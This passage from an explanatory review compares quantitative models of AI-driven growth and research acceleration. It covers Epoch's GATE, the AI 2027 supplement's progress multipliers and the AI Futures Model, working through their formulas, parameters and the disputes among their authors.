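| 10 times as much | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 times as much | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The difference grows as AI takes over more tasks. If AI could do 90% of them in unlimited amounts, output would be 10 times its original level if no workers moved to the remaining tasks, and about 45 times if they all did.

Erdil and colleagues nevertheless write that reallocation typically has only modest effects on the path of growth. One reason is GATE's fast growth. At 20% a year, the economy makes up a 1.6-fold difference in about two and a half years. The difference also disappears at full automation, when no human-only tasks remain.

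*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports simulations that partly support this. With the default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho then ruled out reallocation, made investors unsure whether AI could ever automate more than 30% of tasks, and reduced the apparent returns to research. Growth was still 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it passed 30% a year around full automation. Because they made all three changes together, the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of reallocation, but it suggests that immobile workers would delay very fast growth rather than prevent it.

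### From output to better software

The planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. It chooses the split that maximizes a typical household's satisfaction over time, counting future consumption for less than present consumption. By default, it knows exactly how automation will proceed.

Software then improves at the rate

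growth of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × (1 − log S/log S_max)

S is software efficiency, measured as the number of 2025 operations that one operation is now worth, so it starts at 1. I is yearly spending on software research. The constant θ makes the formula match the starting rate of progress, which Epoch puts at 70% a year. The exponent φ sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ is the parallelization penalty. The last factor falls from 1 to 0 as S approaches its ceiling, S_max. Hardware efficiency follows the same formula, with its own constants and ceiling.

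The penalty is severe, since Epoch's default for λ is 0.14. Doubling the research budget makes software improve only 10% faster, and doubling the rate of progress takes about 140 times as much money. Epoch started with a value of 0.4 for human labour, based on data from the chess program Stockfish. It then multiplied this by 0.35 because more money does not buy proportionally more research. Doubling spending raises the amount of research by only 27%. The result isn't directly comparable with Davidson's λ of 0.7, which applies to research input after any such price effects.

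Automation speeds up research only slightly through this indirect route. In the example above, with ten times as much work on the automated half of tasks, output rises to 1.6 times its original level if no workers move and 2.3 times if they all do. If the planner spends the same share of output on software research as before, software improves 7% faster in the first case and 13% faster in the second. Even with unlimited AI and perfect reallocation, it improves only 17% faster.

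Changing the share of output spent on research can matter much more. Epoch estimates that the world spent about $5 billion a year on software research at the start of 2025, out of $110 trillion in total output. Raising this spending to 1% of output would multiply it by 220 and make software improve about 2.1 times as fast, even if AI automated no additional tasks.

GATE's planner chooses changes on this scale. Potlogea and Ho report that its optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, counting chips and factories as well as research. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work sooner is worth a great deal. Actual investment was far lower, and Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. The gap is also a reason to distrust GATE's path for software, because spending drives software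 progress in the model.

One possible explanation is that companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, whereas the planner counts all of it. Epoch's optional "R&D wedge" allows for this by dividing research spending by a constant when the planner estimates what it will achieve. Potlogea and Ho set the constant to 10 and found that investment in 2025 barely changed. The low λ may partly explain this, because dividing spending by 10 lowers the expected rate of progress by only 28%. Golub doubts that companies underinvest, since they also ignore the harm that AI might do.

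### Building compute is a separate bottleneck

The parallelization penalty applies only to research. Chips have their own obstacle, an adjustment cost that rises steeply when the world tries to build them quickly. If g is the amount of new computing power installed in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost is the normal price multiplied by

((1 + ag)^χ − 1)/(χag)

Epoch sets the parameter a, the time over which the industry can comfortably expand, at two years, because it takes about that long to build a chip factory and start production. The exponent χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4. With these values, adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times the normal price per unit, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs 10 times. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so replacing that share costs 2.3 times the normal price.

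A better algorithm improves every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design helps only when someone builds new chips, a distinction Golub considers one of the paper's main contributions. Software research can therefore relieve the shortage of compute without incurring the adjustment cost. But in GATE, the extra effective compute trains AI or runs digital workers rather than going back into software research, and research benefits only if the planner spends some of the resulting output on it.

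### The dispute over investment

Erdil and colleagues make money the input to research partly for simplicity, since the model then does not have to track how many people and AIs do the work. They also argue that total spending becomes a more relevant measure than human labour as AI takes over more research. Users who think people will remain the bottleneck can lower λ.

The second argument is sound in that money can pay for human or AI researchers, but it leaves out the direct feedback in Davidson's model, where better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In GATE, a billion dollars of software research has less effect once software has improved, because φ makes further progress harder.

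Kokotajlo and Lifland object to GATE on these grounds and prefer Davidson's approach. They note that GATE's approach makes takeoff less aggressive, although the model reaches advanced AI somewhat sooner. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that artificial general intelligence arrives in 2034 with GATE's median parameters.

The modelling choice reflects a disagreement about where AI's value will come from. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland's summary, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch argue that most of the value will come from using AI throughout the economy. Research accounts for only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity, while most of the rest comes from giving workers more capital. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research could still quickly produce large new capabilities, even if most of AI's economic value eventually comes from elsewhere.

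Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could improve itself for long on the same chips. They expect the returns to software research, r, to be near or below 1 once they account for the research's need for data and experiment compute. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 before software has become ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r is 4, partly because they give more weight to algorithms that make new abilities possible. Measurements of how much less compute new software needs to match old results may miss such gains.

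A third disagreement is about whether AI research will be automated before or after most other work. Erdil and Barnett argue that it takes such a broad range of abilities that AI may automate it after most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to automate it early, because they have strong incentives and easy access to the data, and the work is cognitive. They point out that coding has been among the kinds of work most exposed to automation so far.

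GATE can't settle this dispute because its equations effectively exclude one side's scenario. Potlogea and Ho explain that in GATE, software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. They therefore say that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it, in which AI rapidly improves itself without much change in economic growth.

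Epoch also warns that GATE will probably predict poorly near and after full automation. In the model, more training is useful mainly because it lets AI do more of the tasks that people do. Once AI can do them all, the planner stops training, although better AI might do valuable work that no person could.

### The ceiling on software

Kokotajlo and Lifland also object that GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency is only 10,000 times today's level, compared with 10^12 in Davidson's model. The table in the paper's parameter appendix lists a default of 10,000, but the explanation below it gives 100,000. Epoch's online documentation uses 10,000 throughout, so Kokotajlo and Lifland are right about the default.

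Epoch calls the number highly speculative and considers three ways to estimate it. A theoretical argument about the smallest network that could classify images suggests that an existing image classifier could have been trained with about 10 billion times less compute. A comparison with the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years suggests a possible gain of about 10^12. The third approach assumes that algorithms, which recently improved about 10,000-fold in ten years, will improve by another factor of 10,000. The default matches this last and lowest estimate, and Epoch thinks progress will more likely than not go at least that far. The documentation lists an allowed range of 100 to 10^12.

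The ceiling slows progress long before software reaches it. With a limit of 10,000, the last factor in the software law has fallen to one half when software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025.

Epoch also gives two values for the other brake, φ. The paper sets it at 0.32, while the online documentation sets the ratio λ/φ at 1.25, which makes φ about 0.11. Epoch apparently calculated the paper's φ from the λ of 0.4 for human labour but then used it with the lower λ of 0.14 for money. If research spending rose by 10% a year and there were no ceiling, software would eventually improve by about 4% a year with the paper's values and about 12.5% with the documentation's.

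If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to S. In that case, with the paper's φ of 0.32 and its λ of 0.4 for labour, r is 1.25. The table compares this direct feedback with GATE's rule when research spending stays constant. Each number is the rate of software progress relative to its starting rate.

| Rule and ceiling | Software 10 times as efficient | Software 100 times as efficient |
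|---|---|---|
| GATE, ceiling of 10,000 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| GATE, ceiling of 10^12 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Direct feedback, ceiling of 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Direct feedback, ceiling of 10^12 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

Raising the ceiling in GATE doesn't make software progress accelerate unless spending rises too. If direct feedback is added but the ceiling stays at its default of 10,000, progress slows from the start, even though r is above 1. With direct feedback and a ceiling of 10^12, progress speeds up until it is about 1.5 times as fast as at the beginning. If r were 4, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, progress with direct feedback would accelerate even under the default ceiling, and would roughly double in speed before the ceiling began to slow it down.

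## The AI 2027 supplement: multipliers estimated at capability milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland object that GATE leaves out AI's direct help with research, and they built their own takeoff forecast around that help. They define four milestones in AI ability and estimate a progress multiplier for each, instead of using the share of research that is automated.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier |
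|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the company's best coder on all coding in AI research | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the company's best researcher on all of AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research far better than the best researcher | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task far better than the best human | 2,000 |

The first two milestones also require AI agents to be fast and numerous. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for each of its researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same two conditions for the whole research job, including choosing experiments.

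A superhuman coder automates all coding, so the automated share is the fraction of research that coding used to take up. That fraction could be large, since researchers' descriptions in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* suggest that planning takes relatively little of a project's time and engineering takes more. Still, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 5 only in an extreme case. Even if coding became 100 times as fast, it would need to have taken up 81% of the original research loop, which also includes the time experiments spend running.

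### How faster coding becomes a factor of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, because the AIs work faster than human coders, outnumber them, and all match the best of them. They expect running experiments, and deciding what to run next, to become the bottlenecks. So they ask how a nearly unlimited supply of code could help a company get more out of the chips it has.

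| Effect of abundant coding | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips can concentrate on the best project | 1.5 | 3 |
| Experiments can be smaller | 1.2 | 2 |
| Bugs and uninformative runs waste less compute | 1.2 | 2 |
| Each experiment can test more | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| AI coders share the same blind spots | 0.8 | 1 |

The first effect is the largest. Suppose a company's most valuable project gets a fifth of its chips. If the project got all of them today, it would go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment could start soon after the last one finished, and the project could go about five times as fast. The gain for the company as a whole is smaller, since its other projects have to wait.

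The midpoints of these ranges, taken on a logarithmic scale, multiply to 5.8. Treating the five guesses as independent gives a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. If all five were too high or too low together, the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.9 to 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider than the 90% interval, and they settle on a multiplier of 5.

The company mainly reallocates compute here. In Davidson's model, much of the gain comes from people moving to tasks that AI can't do yet, but none of these five factors represents coders switching to choosing experiments. Without the concentration of chips on the best project, the product of the factors would be only 2.8.

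Researchers disagree about how much a better allocation of staff and chips would speed up a project. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered a company with 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast as a person. One expected better allocation to speed up a project by 5%, and another by 20%. A third thought it would help about as much as eliminating bugs, which they estimated would give a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times. A fourth said it hardly mattered, and the fifth expected a factor of 10 to 100. Three of the five answers were therefore below the low estimate of 1.5, even though the scenario had more AI labour than a superhuman coder provides.

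### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

To estimate a multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first extended the list of effects. They added a factor of 1.5 to 3 each for better allocation of compute, better debugging and smaller experiments, and a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 for richer experiments. They also added two gains in research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. More thought about each choice would contribute a factor of 2 to 8, and better judgement a factor of 1.5 to 5. Finally, they included a factor of 0.3 to 1 for blind spots, which could reduce the total.

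The midpoints multiply to about 74. Multiplying that by the superhuman coder's own multiplier gives about 370 if the coder's multiplier is 5 and about 430 if it is 5.8. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900, but set the result aside because it feels too high.

However, the AI 2027 supplement uses the same method to estimate the superhuman coder's multiplier and has no second method to check it against. It acknowledges that the implausible 417 is a reason to lower the coder's multiplier. If the method exaggerates both multipliers in the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, so that 417 should be 25, then 5.8 should be about 2.5. But the calculation leaves out any help the coder gives with choosing experiments, and that help would raise its multiplier.

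Forethought's interviews show a similar problem with multiplying separate guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the researchers' estimates for individual effects multiply to about 14 on average, compared with about 5 when the researchers estimated the overall speedup directly. Much of the gap comes from one researcher, whose separate estimates multiply to nearly 3,000 but whose direct answer was 20. Two others' separate estimates multiply to less than 2.

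#### Building up from faster staff

The second method starts with a company whose staff all become digital copies of themselves and work 30 times as fast. The company still has the same chips, so each hour of work gets a thirtieth of the computing power.

Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to estimate how much this would slow research. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered a similar poll on Slack, and their median answer was 1.18 times as fast. The six also estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they think research at the leading companies depends more on compute. In their summary, they attribute the 40% to a survey, but it is largely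 their own judgement.

They then extended the estimate from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. Their formula assumes that every tenfold cut in compute reduces speed by the same proportion:

remaining speed = 0.4^(log 30/log 10)

The AI 2027 supplement gives the answer as 22%, but the formula gives 26%. The lower number could still be closer to the truth if compute becomes a tighter bottleneck as it gets scarcer. Multiplied by 30, 22% gives a speedup of 6.6, which the supplement rounds to 7, and 26% gives 7.8. The adjustment to the poll changes the speedup more, since the original 60% would have given 14.

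Lifland and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether to adjust for AIs' ability to work around the clock. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo would leave it at 7, partly because he thinks round-the-clock work is less valuable than faster thinking.

Three more steps turn this company into one with superhuman AI researchers:

- There are 30 times as many workers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate makes progress 3 times as fast (90% interval 1.5 to 6). The extra workers could check experiment designs, watch runs and stop them early, or pursue theory that needs few chips.
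- Every worker becomes as good as the best one, for a factor of 2.5. Eight friends of the authors who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster a company with only its best researchers would be than one with only median researchers. The median answer was 6.25, against the authors' own earlier guess of 4. Because a real company already has a mixture of both, they use the square root.
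- The workers are now mostly copies of each other and share the same blind spots, which multiplies progress by 0.25 to 0.95.

The four factors multiply to about 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

The first two factors imply separate penalties for speed and for copies. A speedup of 7 from working 30 times as fast corresponds to an exponent of 0.57 (30^0.57 is about 7), close to Redwood Research's 0.55 for labour. A further factor of 3 from 30 times as many workers corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, far below Davidson's λ of 0.7, which would give a factor of about 11. The interval of 1.5 to 6 for this factor corresponds to exponents from 0.12 to 0.53, so even its upper end implies more crowding than Davidson assumed. But the comparison isn't exact, because Davidson's model treats limited experiment compute separately, while the factor of 3 already allows for it.

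#### Starting from the interviews

The third method uses the direct estimates from Forethought's March 2024 interviews. The five researchers estimated how long a given amount of AI progress would take in the automated company.

| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time needed in the automated company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years |
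| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year |

The resulting speedups range from 1.5 to 20, with a geometric mean of about 5. Without the researcher who expected 60 years of progress in three years, the mean would be 3.5. Forethought found its interviewees through personal contacts and thinks they mainly represent researchers who expect fast progress.

The researchers estimated a multiplier of 5 for the overall pace of AI progress, about half of which comes from larger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore doubled the 5 to get a multiplier for software alone. They then multiplied by 2.5 to account for every AI being as good as the best researcher, and report 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

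The AI 2027 supplement describes the close agreement between the second and third methods as surprising, and adopts 25. But both methods use the same factor of 2.5, and they give different software multipliers for the same scenario. With 30 copies of every employee, all working 30 times as fast, the second method gives 21 and the third gives 10. The final results match because the second method then deducts about half for shared blind spots. The third makes no such deduction, although it also replaces a varied staff with copies of the best. With the same deduction, its final result would be about 12.

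### Above the best human researcher

For the superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland reused their survey of eight friends. The median answer was that a company of the best researchers would progress 3.25 times as fast as a company of median researchers, counting only differences in research taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as exceeding the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. This multiplies progress by 3.25², or roughly 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

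Reaching artificial superintelligence would take about 1.25 more jumps as large as the one that raised the progress multiplier from 25 to 250. At a tenfold increase per jump, the multiplier would be about 4,400. The AI 2027 supplement lowers this to 2,000 to allow for diminishing returns.

These estimates assume that an improvement in skill beyond the best human is worth about as much as an equal improvement within the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no sign of the gains levelling off among top researchers. They guess that the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments. The survey compares only existing researchers, so it provides no evidence for this guess.

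Very large multipliers are also hard to interpret. A multiplier compares AI's progress with what people could have achieved alone, but a superintelligence might make discoveries that people never would, and for those the multiplier would be infinite. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading numbers like this as a rough average over areas where AI is faster and areas where people could not have succeeded at all.

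### From multipliers to calendar time

The multipliers show how fast AI-assisted research goes, but not how much research separates one milestone from the next. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that amount in human-only time, which is how long the company's human researchers would need without AI or additional chips.

The AI 2027 supplement gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, because it's hard to predict which skills AI will find difficult. Otherwise, its median for the human-only time between the two is four years. It estimates about two years if researchers only had to build training exercises for the missing skills. The estimate rises to about five if those exercises required more compute than the coder's training did, or if AI first needed a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from less data.

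For the next gap, the AI 2027 supplement assumes that each doubling of cumulative research multiplies ability by a fixed factor. It counts ten years of research to reach an AI that matches the company's median researcher and five more to match the best one, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The jump from there to a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 to 33.75 years. That takes about 19 more years of human-only research.

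The AI 2027 supplement also uses this calculation to get its high estimate for r, the returns to software research. It estimates that growth by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings, would multiply the value of AI's research by about 5, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of 4. If people needed ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to the best, r would be 2.3, and the human-only time to the superintelligent AI researcher would rise from 19 years to 60.

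The multiplier also grows as AI crosses each gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, so the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each additional bit of progress. If M₀ is the multiplier at the start of the gap, M₁ the multiplier at the end, and x the fraction of the human-only work already done, then

multiplier = M₀ × (M₁/M₀)^x

Halfway from 5 to 25, for example, the multiplier is about 11. If the whole gap would take people T years, adding up the time for each small piece of progress gives

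calendar time = T × (1/M₀ − 1/M₁)/ln(M₁/M₀)

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The three gaps would take 118 years of human-only research, but take about ten months with AI. The supplement's simulation gives medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years for the gaps. The first median is lower than in the ten-month estimate because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first gap takes no time.

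If the multiplier stayed at 5 until the superhuman AI researcher arrived, rather than rising gradually, the first gap would take 0.8 years instead of 0.4. Even with the rise, the first half of the work takes about 70% of the calendar time in that gap, so the gap's length depends more on the starting multiplier than on the final one.

Calendar time is inversely proportional to the multipliers. If all four were half as large, which is roughly what the problems with the 5 and the 25 suggest, the 10 months would become 20. The human-only times are much less certain. Their 80% intervals are 2.3 to 380 years for the second gap and 2.4 to 1,000,000 years for the third. Kokotajlo and Lifland include this uncertainty in the simulation but keep the multipliers fixed, which they list as a limitation.

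The supplement also includes estimates from three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Their median estimate of the human-only time for the second gap was 11.5 years, and their median estimate of the time AI would take to cross it was one year. These medians imply an average multiplier of about 12, compared with 64 in the calculation above. The forecasters apparently thought less research remained but expected AI to speed it up far less.

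### Partial automation before the superhuman coder

The takeoff forecast begins when all coding is automated. The companion timelines model covers the earlier period, when AI does only part of the coding. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates how much progress is needed to reach a superhuman coder, measured in months at the 2024 pace. As AI gets closer to that level, it speeds up software research, so the remaining progress takes less time.

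The AI 2027 supplement's model also doesn't include a variable for the share of research that is automated. The multiplier depends on how much of the progress from today's AI to the superhuman coder is complete. When half of that progress is complete, AI might do far more or far less than half of the coding.

For the superhuman coder itself, Jurkovic's median multiplier is 5.5 and Lifland's is 8.5, and their 80% intervals are 2 to 20 and 2.5 to 40. In their worked example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. They intended to interpolate only the extra speed that AI provides, which is the multiplier minus 1. At the start this is 0.1, and at the end it is 7.5, or 75 times as much. If p is the fraction of progress completed, the formula is

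multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × 75^p

In December 2025, they disclosed that their code had interpolated the whole multiplier instead:

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^p

Both formulas start and end at the same values, but they differ greatly in between.

| Progress towards the superhuman coder | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.1 |
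| 75% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The intended formula also makes more sense for the past. When it is extended backwards from today, the multiplier approaches 1, the correct value when AI gives no help. With the formula in the code, the multiplier soon falls below 1, which would mean that earlier AI slowed research down.

Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of AI progress to software, so the multiplier speeds up only that half. At the halfway point, the intended multiplier of 1.9 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, and the code's 3.1 makes it twice as fast. If the superhuman coder were four years away at the 2024 pace, it would arrive after about 31 months with the intended formula and about 25 months with the code's. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error made their median date for the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

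A second problem with the original model was its assumption that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast. In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland explains that this ignored the diminishing returns that Davidson's model includes.

The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because its estimates of how long humans alone would take already include diminishing returns. If people would need four years to make the next advance, an AI with a multiplier of 5 starts on the same advance with the same easy ideas already used up, so dividing four years by five is valid. The timelines model instead applied the multiplier to a past pace of progress that people had sustained partly by adding researchers and chips.

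In May 2025, Lifland added diminishing returns to the timelines model, using the same rule as Davidson. This delayed the median arrival of the superhuman coder by 8 months in one version of the model and 13 months in the other. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the timelines model, lowers the early speedups further, although the extra speed from AI still grows roughly exponentially while full coding automation is far off.

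### Can better experiments get around Amdahl's law?

Some critics use Amdahl's law to argue that the multipliers are impossible. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, they say, research can go at most ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the speed of today's tasks does not limit progress, because AI can also choose better experiments. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, sufficiently valuable experiments could more than double progress. They argue that making experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress by N, whatever happens in the rest of the process.

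The reply is correct as far as it goes. Amdahl's law limits how many times a year a team can go through the research loop, but it says nothing about how much the team learns each time. The two effects multiply:

progress = loops per year × value of each loop

If the value of each loop rises 3.25-fold, as the survey suggests for a company with the best research taste, progress in the supplement's example more than triples without faster implementation.

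This doesn't help justify the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, because people may still choose most of the experiments at that milestone. For the later milestones, suppose a tenth of the work stays at human speed and everything else takes no time, so a team completes ten times as many loops. Each loop would then have to be worth 2.5 times as much as it is now to reach a multiplier of 25, 25 times as much to reach 250, and 200 times as much to reach 2,000.

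Lifland's earlier simulation, from 2024, is one way to test whether such gains are possible. In *Pseudocode for the model*, research teams draw on a pool of 10,000 possible experiments whose values follow a lognormal distribution. A team with research taste T looks at T random experiments and runs the one with the most value per unit of time.

If all experiments take the same time and people choose the best of ten, the gain from better taste depends on how much the experiments differ in value. The table compares a fairly even pool, where one experiment in 40 is worth at least 7 times the median, with a very uneven one, where one in 40 is worth at least 50 times the median.

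| Experiments the AI compares | Gain over people, fairly even pool | Gain over people, very uneven pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 56 |

A gain of 2.5 looks achievable in either pool, so Amdahl's law does not rule out a multiplier of 25. A gain of 25 is possible only in the very uneven pool, where the AI would have to compare about 2,000 experiments each time. Neither pool allows a gain of 200, even if the AI always finds the best experiment. These gains would shrink as teams used up the best experiments.

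Researchers in Forethought's interviews disagreed about which pool of experiments is more realistic. One thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. Another said that many people already choose experiments very well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. If noise lowered the correlation between estimated and true values to 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, for both people and AI, the gains in the very uneven pool would fall to the level of those in the fairly even one.

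The interviewees' estimates varied just as widely. Two expected better-designed experiments to speed up the experimental part of a project by only about 10% to 15%, while two others expected a speedup of at least 2x and as much as 4x or 5x. They were imagining copies of existing staff with more time to think, so their answers are weak evidence about an AI with better judgement than any person.

The simulation also assumes that people and AI choose experiments from the same list. A superintelligent AI might think of experiments that no person would. If even a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, a multiplier of 2,000 would probably require such experiments.

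## The AI Futures Model: coding, experiments and research taste modelled separately

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced their two earlier models with the AI Futures Model. They now calculate the speedup at every moment from how well AI does two kinds of research work, coding and research taste, instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. Coding means everything involved in carrying out experiments, including building the infrastructure. Research taste includes setting the overall direction of research.

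Coding and research taste run into different limits. Lifland told Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that a company that could write any code instantly would still have a fixed number of chips to run it on, whereas better taste gets more out of every experiment.

The first milestone is also easier to reach than before. The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI that, working alone on 5% of a company's chips, could do as much coding as all the company's coders could without AI. It doesn't need the superhuman coder's 30-fold advantages in speed and numbers.

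### From effective compute to automated coding

The model measures AI's abilities by effective compute, E. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve:

coding share = 1.05/(1 + e^(−v × (log E − log E₀)))

Here E₀ sets where the middle of the curve lies and v sets how steep it is. Once the formula reaches 1, AI can do all coding tasks. The curve levels off at 105% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some coding that people do better, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. Kwa, who proposed a simpler alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary. With this ceiling, going from 90% to 100% of coding takes about 40% of the growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 100%, measured on a log scale.

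This share covers only coding. If coding used to take up half of researchers' time, automating half of coding automates a quarter of research.

The curve has to fit estimates of how much AI helps coders today and how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The second estimate originally came from extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons and guessing what horizon an automated coder would need. An AI's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%, measured by how long they take people. The AI Futures Model also assumed that each doubling of the horizon would probably take less effective compute than the one before, since an AI that can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one.

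### How AI and human coders combine

Within a single task, the work of people and AI simply adds up:

work on task i = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Cᵢ

Hᵢ is the number of people on the task, Cᵢ is the computing power used to run AI coders on it, and ηᵢ is how much work AI does per unit of computing power. This efficiency is zero until effective compute, E, reaches Eᵢ, the level the task requires. After that it rises as a power of E/Eᵢ, so AI keeps getting better at tasks it can already do.

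The model therefore has no fixed AI speed, s. The amount of AI coding a company gets depends on its chips and on ηᵢ, which combines the number of AI copies and their speed. The company uses a fixed percentage of its computing power for AI coders and divides it optimally between tasks.

People also move immediately to wherever they are most useful. A CES function then combines the tasks:

coding labour = (average of (work on task i)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

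The default for ρ is −2, a much stronger bottleneck than Davidson's −0.5. If AI can do half of all coding, and does ten times as much on each automated task as people do on each remaining one, coding labour rises 2.81-fold. Unlimited AI would raise it only 2.83-fold, or 1.4-fold if people did not move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. Under Davidson's rule, the maximum for the same share is 8-fold.

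The AI Futures Model defines coding uplift as coding labour with AI divided by coding labour without it. At the end of 2025, its median estimate for AI companies was about 1.8, equivalent to each company employing 80% more coders.

The model then applies a parallelization penalty by raising coding labour to the power λ, which is 0.5 by default. It uses the same exponent for people and AI, although one of its authors agrees that separate penalties would be better.

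### From code to experiments

More code is useful only if the company has chips to test it on. The model combines coding and experiment compute into experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work done per year:

throughput = (α × K^ρₓ + (1−α) × L^ρₓ)^(1/ρₓ)

L is coding labour after the parallelization penalty. K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because doubling the chips less than doubles what a company learns from them. The median for ρₓ is about −0.155, which implies a mild bottleneck.

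Lifland told Filan that, as he recalled, unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold with today's chips and research taste. If K and L both start at 1, that limit requires the weight α to be about 0.66. The same weights imply that a company with a tenth of its experiment compute would work at 36% of its current speed, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in the AI 2027 supplement. They also imply that unlimited compute with today's coders would make experiments about 1,000 times as fast.

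The table shows these steps for two cases. In the first, AI does half of all coding tasks in unlimited amounts. In the second, it does all of them, and coding uplift is 32, the median value in the full model when the automated coder arrives.

| Quantity, relative to no AI | Half of coding automated | All coding automated |
|---|---|---|
| Coding labour | 2.8 | 32 |
| After the parallelization penalty | 1.7 | 5.7 |
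| Experiment throughput | 1.2 | 1.7 |

According to Lifland, an AI that only has to match the human coders can give an uplift of 32 because, by the time it can replace people at the hardest coding tasks, it will be far better than they are at most others. People can then concentrate on the tasks where AI is weakest. If everyone worked on the hardest tenth of coding and AI did unlimited amounts of the rest, uplift would also be about 32.

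The 1.7 figure is uncertain mainly because nobody knows how much unlimited coding would help. The model's 90% interval for that gain runs from 2-fold to about 200-fold. With the other values unchanged, full coding automation would raise throughput by a factor of 1.2 at the low end and 2.5 at the high end.

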